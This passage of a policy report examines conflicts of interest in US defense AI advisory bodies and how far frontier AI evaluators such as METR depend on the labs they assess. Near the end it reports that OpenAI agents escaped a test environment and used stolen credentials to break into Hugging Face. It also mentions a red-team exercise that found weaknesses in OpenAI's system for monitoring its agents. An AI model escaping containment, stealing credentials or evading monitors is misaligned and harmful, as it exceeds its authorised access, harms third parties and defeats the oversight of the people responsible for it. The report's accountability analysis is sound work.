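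McFadden, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected that argument on June 1, 2020, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. *Soucie v. David*, the case about the Garwin report on the supersonic transport, had defined an agency as a unit with "substantial independent authority". In 1974 Congress widened the definition, for open-records purposes only, to include any "establishment in the executive branch". He reasoned that the AI commission failed the older test, because it could only study and recommend, but met the newer one. It was therefore an agency under the open-records law, and because it could only advise, it could also be an advisory committee. McFadden also noted that the same 2018 act had exempted a cybersecurity commission from both laws but had not exempted the AI commission.

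The government also argued that the commission was exempt because FACA does not cover a committee made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, and it claimed that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees. McFadden found them neither permanent nor part-time, since they held appointments to a temporary body, had other jobs, and met irregularly. He cited a 1993 appeals court warning that agencies could easily avoid FACA if they could put private citizens on the payroll for a few days.

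EPIC won because McFadden issued an order of mandamus, an unusual remedy that compels officials to perform a duty. EPIC did not claim that FACA itself lets citizens sue, and McFadden dismissed its claims under the law that people normally use to challenge agencies, because the commission was not an agency in that sense. Mandamus requires the plaintiff's right to be "clear and indisputable", so a plaintiff with a less clear-cut case could lose even if the committee's meetings ought to be open.

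After the ruling, the commission held public meetings, and it approved its final report at one of them on March 1, 2021. The public had access for the last nine months of work on the report, after more than a year without it. The government and EPIC settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

The commission released documents to EPIC in 14 batches. An internal report on China described the "draconian" consequences of China's use of AI, yet called mass surveillance "a killer application" for the technology. Emails with the correspondents' names blacked out discussed a footnote attacking the European Union's privacy law. The releases also included a presentation in favor of AI tools that screen job applicants, as well as emails from Schmidt and from the Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle commissioners. EPIC's summaries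 of the releases do not describe any email in which a commissioner steered a recommendation toward an employer. EPIC had good reason to publicize such an email, though redactions could have hidden it.

The documents did show that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure. According to Guyer, most of the commissioners' forms were 7 to 11 pages long. EPIC later noted that the government had withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's disclosure.

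### The commission's advice and Schmidt's investments

The final report ran to 756 pages (Miller 2021, *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*). Its best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The commissioners wrote, "If anything, this report underplays the investments America will need to make." The Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal 2023 added $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations. Schmidt said the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

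Senator Elizabeth Warren set these figures beside Schmidt's business interests in a December 2022 letter to Defense Secretary Austin. Citing reports by CNBC and Protocol, a technology news site, Senator Warren's office (2022) wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in companies focused on AI. His venture capital firm is called Innovation Endeavors. The main investments reported from his time on the two bodies are these:

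| Investment | Who invested | Link to his public work |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion Defense, military AI software | Innovation Endeavors, with Schmidt on the company's board | Invested while he chaired both bodies; the Air Force selected the company for contracts worth up to $950 million |
| Duality Technologies | Innovation Endeavors | Won DARPA contracts while he chaired the commission |
| Beacon, AI for freight logistics | Schmidt personally | Disclosed to the government, but not publicly tied to his commission work until 2022 |
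| A $17 million stake in an investment fund | His private foundation | Made in 2019, while he chaired the commission |

The last item comes from *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, an account by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project of his dealings with China while he was publicly warning about its AI.

Rebellion is the most awkward case. Its founders included Chris Lynch, who had led the Pentagon's move to a single cloud provider. Innovation Endeavors invested in the company a month after Schmidt left Alphabet in June 2019. Carter, who had created the innovation board, also advised the company. Rebellion's website had no biography of Schmidt but linked his photograph to his page on the innovation board's site, so customers could easily see the connection.

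It is well documented that Schmidt urged the government to use more AI while he and his firm held stakes in companies selling it. The evidence is thin for critics' inferences that his advice won these companies business or that he shaped it for that purpose. Guyer dates Rebellion's Air Force award to November 2020, four months before the commission's final report, so the report cannot have led to it, though earlier advice from either body might have helped. The $950 million was a ceiling, and the company may have received far less. The $32 billion was for research, which has a different budget from most military software. Warren wrote only that the recommendations "could" direct funds to Schmidt and his partners.

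Schmidt openly acknowledged his overlapping roles at the commission's first public event, in November 2019. Sitting beside a Google official and the general who had run Project Maven, he joked that he worked "with and for both of them". But he declined Guyer's request for an interview. When Guyer asked why the commission used Google's email and document software, a spokesperson replied that the staff had chosen it without Schmidt's input.

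Warren asked the Pentagon whether Schmidt had received any waivers, whether anyone had told him to sell the Beacon stake or step aside, and whether the department had known about Innovation Endeavors' holdings. She asked for answers by January 17, 2023, but there seems to be no public reply. Schmidt may have followed every instruction he received, or he may have received none, because section 208 would not have required him to recuse himself from most of what the two bodies discussed.

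Warren promoted a bill that would make agencies publish advisory committee members' ethics and recusal information, which would have answered most of her questions. The bill would also hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal employees. That change would matter less here, because section 208 covers only particular matters, even for full-time officials.

After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt funded a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he formed with Work and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. As a private nonprofit, it does not have to open its meetings or files to the public. At its 2025 exhibition in Washington, drones flew above a crowd of technology executives, Army officers and politicians (Goldman, 2025). Louie, the venture capitalist on the commission, became chief executive of America's Frontier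 Fund, an investment organization with ties to Schmidt, according to the Tech Transparency Project. The same group argued in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that Schmidt had helped shape a law that subsidizes computer chips and could benefit his investments.

In December 2022, Schmidt and Work published an article in *The Atlantic* urging the Pentagon to develop and field AI rapidly. Responsible Statecraft (2022) complained that the magazine had not told readers about Innovation Endeavors. Schmidt had by then joined another advisory body created by Congress, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, but the disclosure rules for government advisers cover what they tell officials and don't apply to magazines.

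### Did the companies capture the boards?

Several facts fit badly with the simple account that technology companies took over the boards and used them to sell products. Google, the company with the strongest presence on the innovation board, withdrew from the Pentagon's big cloud competition, which Microsoft won. Google's work on Maven set off protests and resignations among its staff.

Schmidt's central advice was also right. He told Pentagon leaders that AI would transform everything they did, and they are now reorganizing much of their technology work around it. JASON, whose professors had no products to sell, was more cautious in its 2017 report. An adviser with money at stake can still be correct, and executives who were building the technology had seen how fast it was moving. But the officials who listened to Schmidt could not easily tell his foresight from his sales pitch, because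 he would have told them much the same thing if he had been wrong.

The best evidence against the simple account is the innovation board's work on ethics. In 2019, with Schmidt as chairman, the board proposed principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted them in February 2020. There were five:

- **Responsible:** people must exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI.
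- **Equitable:** the department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff must understand the technology well enough to use it properly, and its data sources, design and documentation must be open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
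- **Governable:** people must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

A board that cared only about sales would have had little reason to propose two of these principles, because they would raise vendors' costs or reduce their control. Traceability would require a company to explain where its data came from, which makers of commercial AI often prefer to keep private. The reliability principle would require the Pentagon to test a general-purpose model separately for each military use, and to keep testing as the model changed. JASON had asked for something similar in 2017.

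A less flattering explanation is that published principles could reassure engineers at technology companies and make it easier for their employers to sell to the Pentagon. The Maven protests had shown that a company's engineers could block its military work, and Schmidt spoke publicly of a "general concern in the tech community" that the military would use its products to kill people wrongly. This motive is plausible, but no document here establishes it, and the principles could have protected soldiers and civilians whatever the reason for writing them.

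They were weak because they were department policy, which a later secretary could ignore without asking Congress. They also stated their goals in general language, with no test that a system had to pass and no outside body to check compliance.

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy for adopting AI quickly leaves out the department's own rules for adopting it safely, Washington Technology reported. It instead directs officials to add new contract language on lawful use. The omission does not formally repeal the rules, and Washington Technology did not report a repeal. One former senior defense official told the publication that the omission mattered less than it seemed, because strict testing would keep bad software out of service regardless of the policy documents. That reassurance is weaker because Hegseth had halved the office that oversees operational testing eight months before the strategy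 was released.

The innovation board could not protest, because later that month Hegseth merged it into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. That board cannot ask on its own initiative whether the Pentagon still follows the principles.

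## Project Meridian: a 2026 weapons study co-led by contractors

Eight months after merging the two boards, Hegseth turned to a new group for advice on the Pentagon's future weapons. In a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico on September 30, 2026, he announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare. The Pentagon named its three leaders the same day: Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, which launches military satellites; Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons; and Newt Gingrich, who was Speaker of the House when Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

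Hegseth wrote in a memo that the group should identify the weapons and technologies that would give the country "overmatch for the 21st century and beyond", and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, later sued over the project, and their *Complaint* (2026) gives the deadline for the project's findings as January 28, 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America’s future wars*, reported that the study covers everything from underground fighting to the space between the Earth and the Moon, and that a new command for autonomous warfare is also coming.

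Emil Michael, the under secretary who also assigns work to the merged board, oversees the study. On October 2, MITRE announced that the Pentagon had commissioned it to lead the study, with Musk, Luckey and Gingrich as co-directors. The group had already held two closed meetings, on September 30 and October 1. According to The Dispute Index, the department said that a center run by MITRE would manage the study and write the final report.

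### The members and their companies

Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) names three other members, all executives or directors of companies that sell to the government.

| Member | Position | Company's government business |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (co-director) | Head of SpaceX | Rocket launches and satellite services |
| Palmer Luckey (co-director) | Founder of Anduril | Drones, autonomous weapons and related software |
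| Safra Catz | Executive vice chair of Oracle's board | Databases and cloud computing |
| Rick Smith | Chief executive of Axon | Tasers, body cameras and drones |
| Bob Smith | Director of Parsons | Engineering, including work on missile defense |

Catz also sat on Schmidt's AI commission.

By the plaintiffs' count, 19 of Meridian's 21 members work in the private sector. That includes anyone who works outside government, whether or not they have anything to sell, so it is weak evidence of conflicts of interest. CREW's *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth’s illegal "Future of Warfare" committee* counts Musk, Luckey and "more than a dozen" others with substantial financial interests in the recommendations. That makes at least 15 of 21 members, or about 70 percent, compared with 30 percent on the Defense Policy Board of 2003 and 40 percent on the one Hegseth named in June 2026. The plaintiffs have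 reason to count generously and used their own definition, but the gap is large enough that a stricter count would probably still put Meridian well above both boards.

The money at stake is hard to measure. Federal News Network reported that SpaceX had received more than $8 billion in defense contracts in 2026 and that Anduril had secured about $25 billion over an unspecified period. The Anduril figure probably includes the maximum value of contracts under which the Pentagon may order much less. Raw Story estimated Anduril's federal funding over a recent period at only about $1.25 billion. The plaintiffs put the Pentagon's budget at $1.5 trillion, so a recommendation that moved one percent of it toward drones or satellites would shift $15 billion, nearly twice SpaceX's reported total for the year.

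Hegseth put Musk and Luckey in charge of the study, but officials could get their knowledge by calling them as witnesses. There is a good argument for consulting them. SpaceX cut the cost of reaching orbit with reusable rockets, and Anduril develops many of its products with its own money before the Pentagon asks for them. Few professors know as much as they do about why the Pentagon buys new technology slowly.

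### When a contractor's group escapes the advisory committee law

FACA applies to a group that an agency "established or utilized" to obtain advice. Courts also look for an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. Meridian seems to meet those three conditions, since it has named leaders, a list of members and a deadline. The dispute is over whether the Pentagon established or utilized the group or whether it belongs to MITRE.

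The congressional negotiators who settled FACA's final text in 1972 wrote that it would not apply to organizations with contracts to advise agencies. In 1989 the Supreme Court read the law's word "utilized" narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*. The Justice Department routinely asked an American Bar Association committee to rate candidates for judgeships, so it used the committee in the everyday sense. But the Court held that FACA did not apply, because Congress could not have meant to regulate every private group that officials consult. Public Citizen, which lost that case, is also one of the groups suing over Meridian.

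A year later the federal appeals court in Washington applied that reasoning to contractors in *Food Chemical News v. Young*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had hired a federation of scientific societies to study food safety, and the federation formed a panel of experts. A trade newsletter sued to get into the panel's meetings and lost. The court held that the FDA had not established the panel, because the federation had formed it and picked its members, and had not utilized it, because the FDA did not manage or control it.

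In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the same court went further. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted a panel to review its work on benzene and helped plan it, but a contractor selected the panelists, and the court again found that FACA did not apply. An agency can therefore think of a panel, pay for it and influence it without having to open its meetings, as long as the contractor really forms and runs it.

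This reasoning also keeps JASON outside FACA, though no court seems to have ruled on its status. MITRE holds the contract, and JASON picks its own members. If DARPA had placed its three candidates in 2002, it would have weakened JASON's legal position as well as its independence, because a sponsor that picks a panel's members starts to look as if it established the panel.

Meridian has the same host as JASON, but Hegseth commissioned the group, named it and set its task, and the Pentagon announced its leaders. The plaintiffs argue that these facts make it a "prototypical advisory committee" that department leaders created and direct. Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, told Federal News Network that the department and MITRE were trying to present the project as "some kind of contractor-like service", which did not fit the memo.

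The Pentagon's best reply is that MITRE will write the report. If the 21 members advise only MITRE, and MITRE then advises the Pentagon, the arrangement looks more like the one in *Food Chemical News*. The plaintiffs still seem to have the stronger argument, at least about the leaders, because in both contractor cases the contractor chose the people. The court may want to know who selected the other 18 members, since the Pentagon's position improves if MITRE chose them freely.

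The plaintiffs could also argue that MITRE is not an ordinary private contractor. In 1997 the appeals court applied FACA to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, partly because Congress had created the Academy to serve the government. MITRE has no charter from Congress, but it grew out of Air Force work and runs its research centers for federal agencies, so a judge might place it between the Academy and the FDA's contractor.

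Congress responded to the 1997 ruling by exempting the Academy from most of FACA, with conditions. The Academy must publish the names and short biographies of the people it plans to appoint and let the public comment. It may not appoint someone with a relevant conflict of interest unless it discloses the conflict and finds it unavoidable. These conditions would address much of the criticism of Meridian, but they apply only to the Academy and one similar body.

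### The lawsuit so far

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and POGO filed the complaint against the department, Hegseth and Michael in federal court in Washington on November 2. The groups allege that the Pentagon published no charter and no notice of the project's creation, and gave no written reason for closing the meetings. They also allege that Hegseth's memo contains no provisions on conflicts of interest.

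Meridian's opponents are asking the judge to set aside the memo under the Administrative Procedure Act, which EPIC could not use against Schmidt's commission. They may have an easier case than EPIC did because they are challenging a decision by the head of an agency, but they still have to persuade the judge that the memo is a final decision that courts can review.

The balance claim is harder to win because judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce that requirement. To make the claim concrete, POGO asked Hegseth and Michael in late October for a seat on the panel, but got no answer. In the complaint, the groups cite POGO's William Hartung, who has written three books on defense contracting, as the sort of expert the project lacks.

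On November 16 the groups filed a motion for a quick ruling. According to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*, they want the judge to make the Pentagon preserve all the project's records, stop the project's work until it complies with FACA, and keep officials from relying on its recommendations. As of early December, it seems the government has not responded publicly in court and the judge has not ruled.

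The plaintiffs sued 87 days before the deadline, so they have a better chance of affecting the result than the people who challenged the Energy Department's Climate Working Group, who won when the group's report had been public for about six months. Judges are reluctant to stop officials from using a finished report, and the appeals court in Washington has described such an order as a last resort. The request to preserve the records is smaller and probably the easiest to grant, and granting it would let outsiders learn later who wrote what.

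Even if the groups won completely, they would get less than they want. According to *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* (Terrill, 2026), they argue that defense executives should not shape the military's priorities, but FACA does not forbid executives from doing so. The Pentagon could file a charter, add a few members with other views, close most meetings on the ground that they involve classified information, and keep Musk and Luckey as leaders.

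### Can MITRE enforce its safeguards?

Before the suit, a Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applied conflict-of-interest safeguards (McQue and Bowman 2026, *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*). Neither the Pentagon nor MITRE seems to have published those safeguards. MITRE's research centers must follow the general rules for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), including the rule against organizational conflicts of interest, but those rules mainly concern each center's own business and staff.

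The Pentagon also did not tell NPR whether Musk and Luckey were special government employees or contractors, and their companies did not answer questions about possible conflicts. Their status determines which law applies. If they are special government employees, section 208 covers them, but only members of FACA committees can use its easier waiver and its standing exemption for industry-wide rules. By denying that Meridian is a FACA committee, the Pentagon would therefore rule out the two most convenient ways for the study's leaders to take part lawfully.

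If Musk and Luckey instead serve through MITRE, section 208 does not apply, and only MITRE's rules govern their conflicts of interest. Recusal, the usual safeguard, would work poorly in a study of future weapons because it would leave them little to direct. Luckey would have to leave the discussion whenever it turned to drones or autonomous weapons, and Musk whenever it turned to satellites, launches or AI.

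MITRE could also protect the report by keeping control of the text, as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did when people from industry sat on its panels. A MITRE center is to write Meridian's report, so MITRE could in principle treat the co-directors as well-informed witnesses, check their proposals against test results and costs, and publish their disagreements separately. But no vendor directed an OTA study, and a MITRE manager who rejected a proposal from Musk would be overruling someone the defense secretary had personally put in charge.

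That manager would also be disagreeing with MITRE's main source of work. HigherGov lists one order, worth up to $699.9 million, for MITRE to do systems engineering research for the Pentagon and other agencies. The government awarded it without competition, and HigherGov estimates that it supports about 2,700 full-time jobs. The order covers MITRE's costs but includes no fee, so it adds nothing to MITRE's reserves. MITRE's current order to manage JASON also expires a month after Meridian's deadline.

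In the spring of 2025, MITRE announced more than 400 layoffs in Virginia after DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting group, cancelled some of MITRE's contracts. Musk no longer runs DOGE, but MITRE's managers have good reason to remember what he can do to a contractor.

MITRE's trustees would have to support a manager who enforced the rules, and they have ties to the industry too. Six days before the Meridian announcement, Jamison (2026) reported in *Jonathan Moneymaker Joins MITRE Board of Trustees* that MITRE had appointed Moneymaker, the former chief executive of BlueHalo, which is known for its defenses against drones. He had earlier run Boeing's intelligence systems group. The appointment does not make the board look eager to confront the industry, although a former job is a weaker tie than a current one and a nonprofit that works on weapons needs trustees who understand them.

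MITRE has reasons to be strict, since it works for several departments and its business depends on officials believing that it has nothing to sell. On *MITRE*, a page on the website of Michael's office, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, MITRE says its public interest obligation "compels us beyond any one sponsor". Its analysts may well do honest work, as IDA's apparently did on the F-22. But IDA's conflict rules did not restrain its president, and Roma Laster lost her post on the innovation board after trying to apply the Pentagon's rules to Schmidt.

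MITRE could easily make its assurance more convincing by publishing its conflict policy, the co-directors' legal status and a list of the subjects each member has stepped aside from. None of this would reveal military secrets. Unless it does, the public has to trust that MITRE is willing to restrain people its sponsor selected, and earlier cases give little reason for confidence.

### Detachment 201: technology executives in uniform

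The Army had already found a different way to bring in technology executives. In June 2025 it created Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, and commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab and former chief research officer of OpenAI

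Sankar helped develop the idea for the program with Brynt Parmeter, the Pentagon's chief talent management officer, while working for a company that sells software to the Army.

The officers were to serve about 120 hours a year, some of it remotely, while keeping their jobs. The Army wanted them to advise on adopting commercial technology and to encourage other specialists to join. Under the ethics terms reported at the time, the Army would not assign them to projects involving their employers. They also could not share information with their companies or work on projects that might benefit them or their companies financially.

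These terms are clearer than anything the Pentagon has announced about Meridian. Army Reserve officers also have superiors who can give them orders, and federal ethics law treats them as special government employees while they are on active duty solely for training, so section 208 applies to them then. Musk and Luckey may have no such obligations to the Pentagon.

The firewall is weakest in the work where the executives are most useful. The Army can keep Sankar away from Palantir's contracts, but an officer who spends 120 hours a year helping soldiers with software will learn what they lack, and can't set that knowledge aside in the other job. A ban on projects that might bring financial gain is also hard to apply to general advice. If the Army follows advice to buy more commercial AI, Palantir and OpenAI could both benefit even if no project concerns either company.

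Within days of the ceremony, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, one of the officers' employers, a contract worth up to $200 million. Less than two months later, the Army signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion with Palantir, another of the employers. Neither is evidence of favoritism, because such contracts take months to arrange and Palantir's largely combined contracts that it already held. But the Army does not appear to have published the officers' individual assignments or recusals, so outsiders cannot check whether the firewall works.

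## Evaluators of frontier AI: dependence on laboratories and governments

In July 2025, a month after OpenAI's award, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for frontier AI. The main outside bodies that test such models are a British government institute, an American government center and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They mostly study dangers to the public, such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that escape human control. Few of their tests would help a commander decide whether to trust a model with a military task. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to build its own assessment team for that purpose.

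### Government institutes that need the companies' consent

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a task force that had started with £100 million. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. That February the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory on the risks of frontier AI. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any model as safe, and has no say over what the armed forces buy.

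The UK's AI Security Institute tests a model before release only if the company agrees. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs on December 3, 2026, that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Both can be true, since a company may submit one model and withhold the next.

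In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing the 2023 summit where Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah asked whether some conflicts are too large for recusal to solve.

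The American counterpart began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement standards. Congress let it spend up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, chiefly in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. Classified missions were outside its mandate. Lutnick made these changes easily, and a later secretary could redirect the center in the same way.

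In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It did not need DeepSeek's consent, because anyone can download the weights of those models and run them. Evaluators cannot do this with the leading American models, because their makers do not release the weights. CAISI could therefore test a foreign competitor's models more freely than the models its own government was buying.

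Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the defense secretary to form a "cross-functional team" to assess and oversee AI models. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team, and other parts of the department supply its members. By June 2027 the team must produce a common framework for judging models, including standards for performance, testing and security.

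As the buyer, the Pentagon can require access to a model in the contract, and it can supply classified missions for realistic tests. This gives its testing team advantages that the civilian institutes lack. But the officer who leads the team is also responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. In January 2026, Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy set a goal of giving users new models within 30 days of their public release. A team member who wants three more months of tests would be asking the officer to miss that target. The Pentagon's operational test office is better protected because its director reports to Congress, but it has only half its former staff.

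### METR and the terms of access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a project of another nonprofit and took its present name in December 2023. It lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also belongs to a NIST consortium, has a small contract with the European Union's AI office, and works with the British institute. No law gives it a right of access, and it has no military role.

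METR does not take money from AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free use of their models, which it needs for its tests. It also needs the companies to let it in, and the terms have changed:

| Arrangement | What the company could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluations before 2026 | Review the report and approve it before publication | Publish after approval |
| Pilot study of four companies, February to March 2026 | Leave without anyone knowing, until it approved the release of its private information; redact that information | Publish the joint report without approval; mention the redactions it thought important |
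| Study of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether the findings depended on the missing material |

The second row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With unusual candor, METR wrote that its work relies on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the study's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it "refrained from making an unflattering claim" when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

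METR had to decide which claims were too weak to keep, as any careful author does, but it did so while hoping that the companies involved would invite it back. It stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose.

There is also evidence that an evaluator can criticize a laboratory and keep its role. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that automated research posed little risk and said that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey in the report was poor evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents and coarse questions. Anthropic published other risk reports and kept METR as a reviewer, and in October it announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access".

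Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they judge or depend on it. The update names as evaluators SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm that had formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring its model, Claude, to large businesses. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it profits when companies trust Claude. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so it can say that it is keeping a promise. The accord has each company find its own evaluator, much as a sponsor picks the members of its own advisory committee.

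### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, in the last row of the table, is the deepest look an outside evaluator has published into a frontier AI company. Lorica (2026) summarizes the method in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, a small team read internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

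METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

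METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so most readers have to take that evidence on trust. Anthropic told the evaluators it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

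Anthropic's reason for removing passages is respectable. If AI is already speeding up AI research, publishing methods for doing it faster would add to the danger METR was trying to measure. But those methods are also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, and a reader cannot tell which passages the company removed for safety and which it removed to stay ahead of competitors.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, 2026, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the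 same title, and asked for a copy in confidence by December 11. Byrne had the stronger case, because the risk that competitors will learn something is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it privately to legislators.

MIT faced a similar obstacle when it tried to investigate its own laboratory's review of a missile defense test, because the Pentagon held the evidence and kept it classified. With frontier AI, a private company holds the evidence and can cite trade secrets. An evaluator of a model for secret military use would face both classification and trade secrecy.

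METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

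The public wording was accurate but suggested more certainty than Anthropic had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator limited to public documents could not have made that criticism.

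### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

An evaluator working inside a company depends on the company's staff as well as its files. Employees know which logs to ask for and which charts make the product look better than it is, and they will be less helpful if they think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

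OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no more specific reason.

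Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems, believes that OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. It also urges OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

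The accounts do not necessarily conflict. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share a document that the company had not cleared, and the company may have good reasons to punish that. Nobody outside can tell whether this happened without seeing the messages. The dismissals did not end METR's work at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* includes an October 22 report on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

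Even so, every OpenAI employee who deals with METR now knows that a colleague lost his job and understood the reason to be his dealings with METR. The careful ones will probably have a lawyer review their answers first. METR could keep all its formal access and still learn less, and it might not notice. Roma Laster's colleagues probably drew a similar lesson from her removal from the Defense Innovation Board. METR, however, cannot protect the people who help it, because it employs none of them.

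### The Pentagon punishes a vendor's limits

The same companies are under pressure from their military customer. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's highly restricted classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services. That would let the armed forces use a model for anything the law allows, even if the company's own terms forbid it.

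Anthropic refused to drop its bans on government use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in autonomous weapons that attack targets without human intervention.

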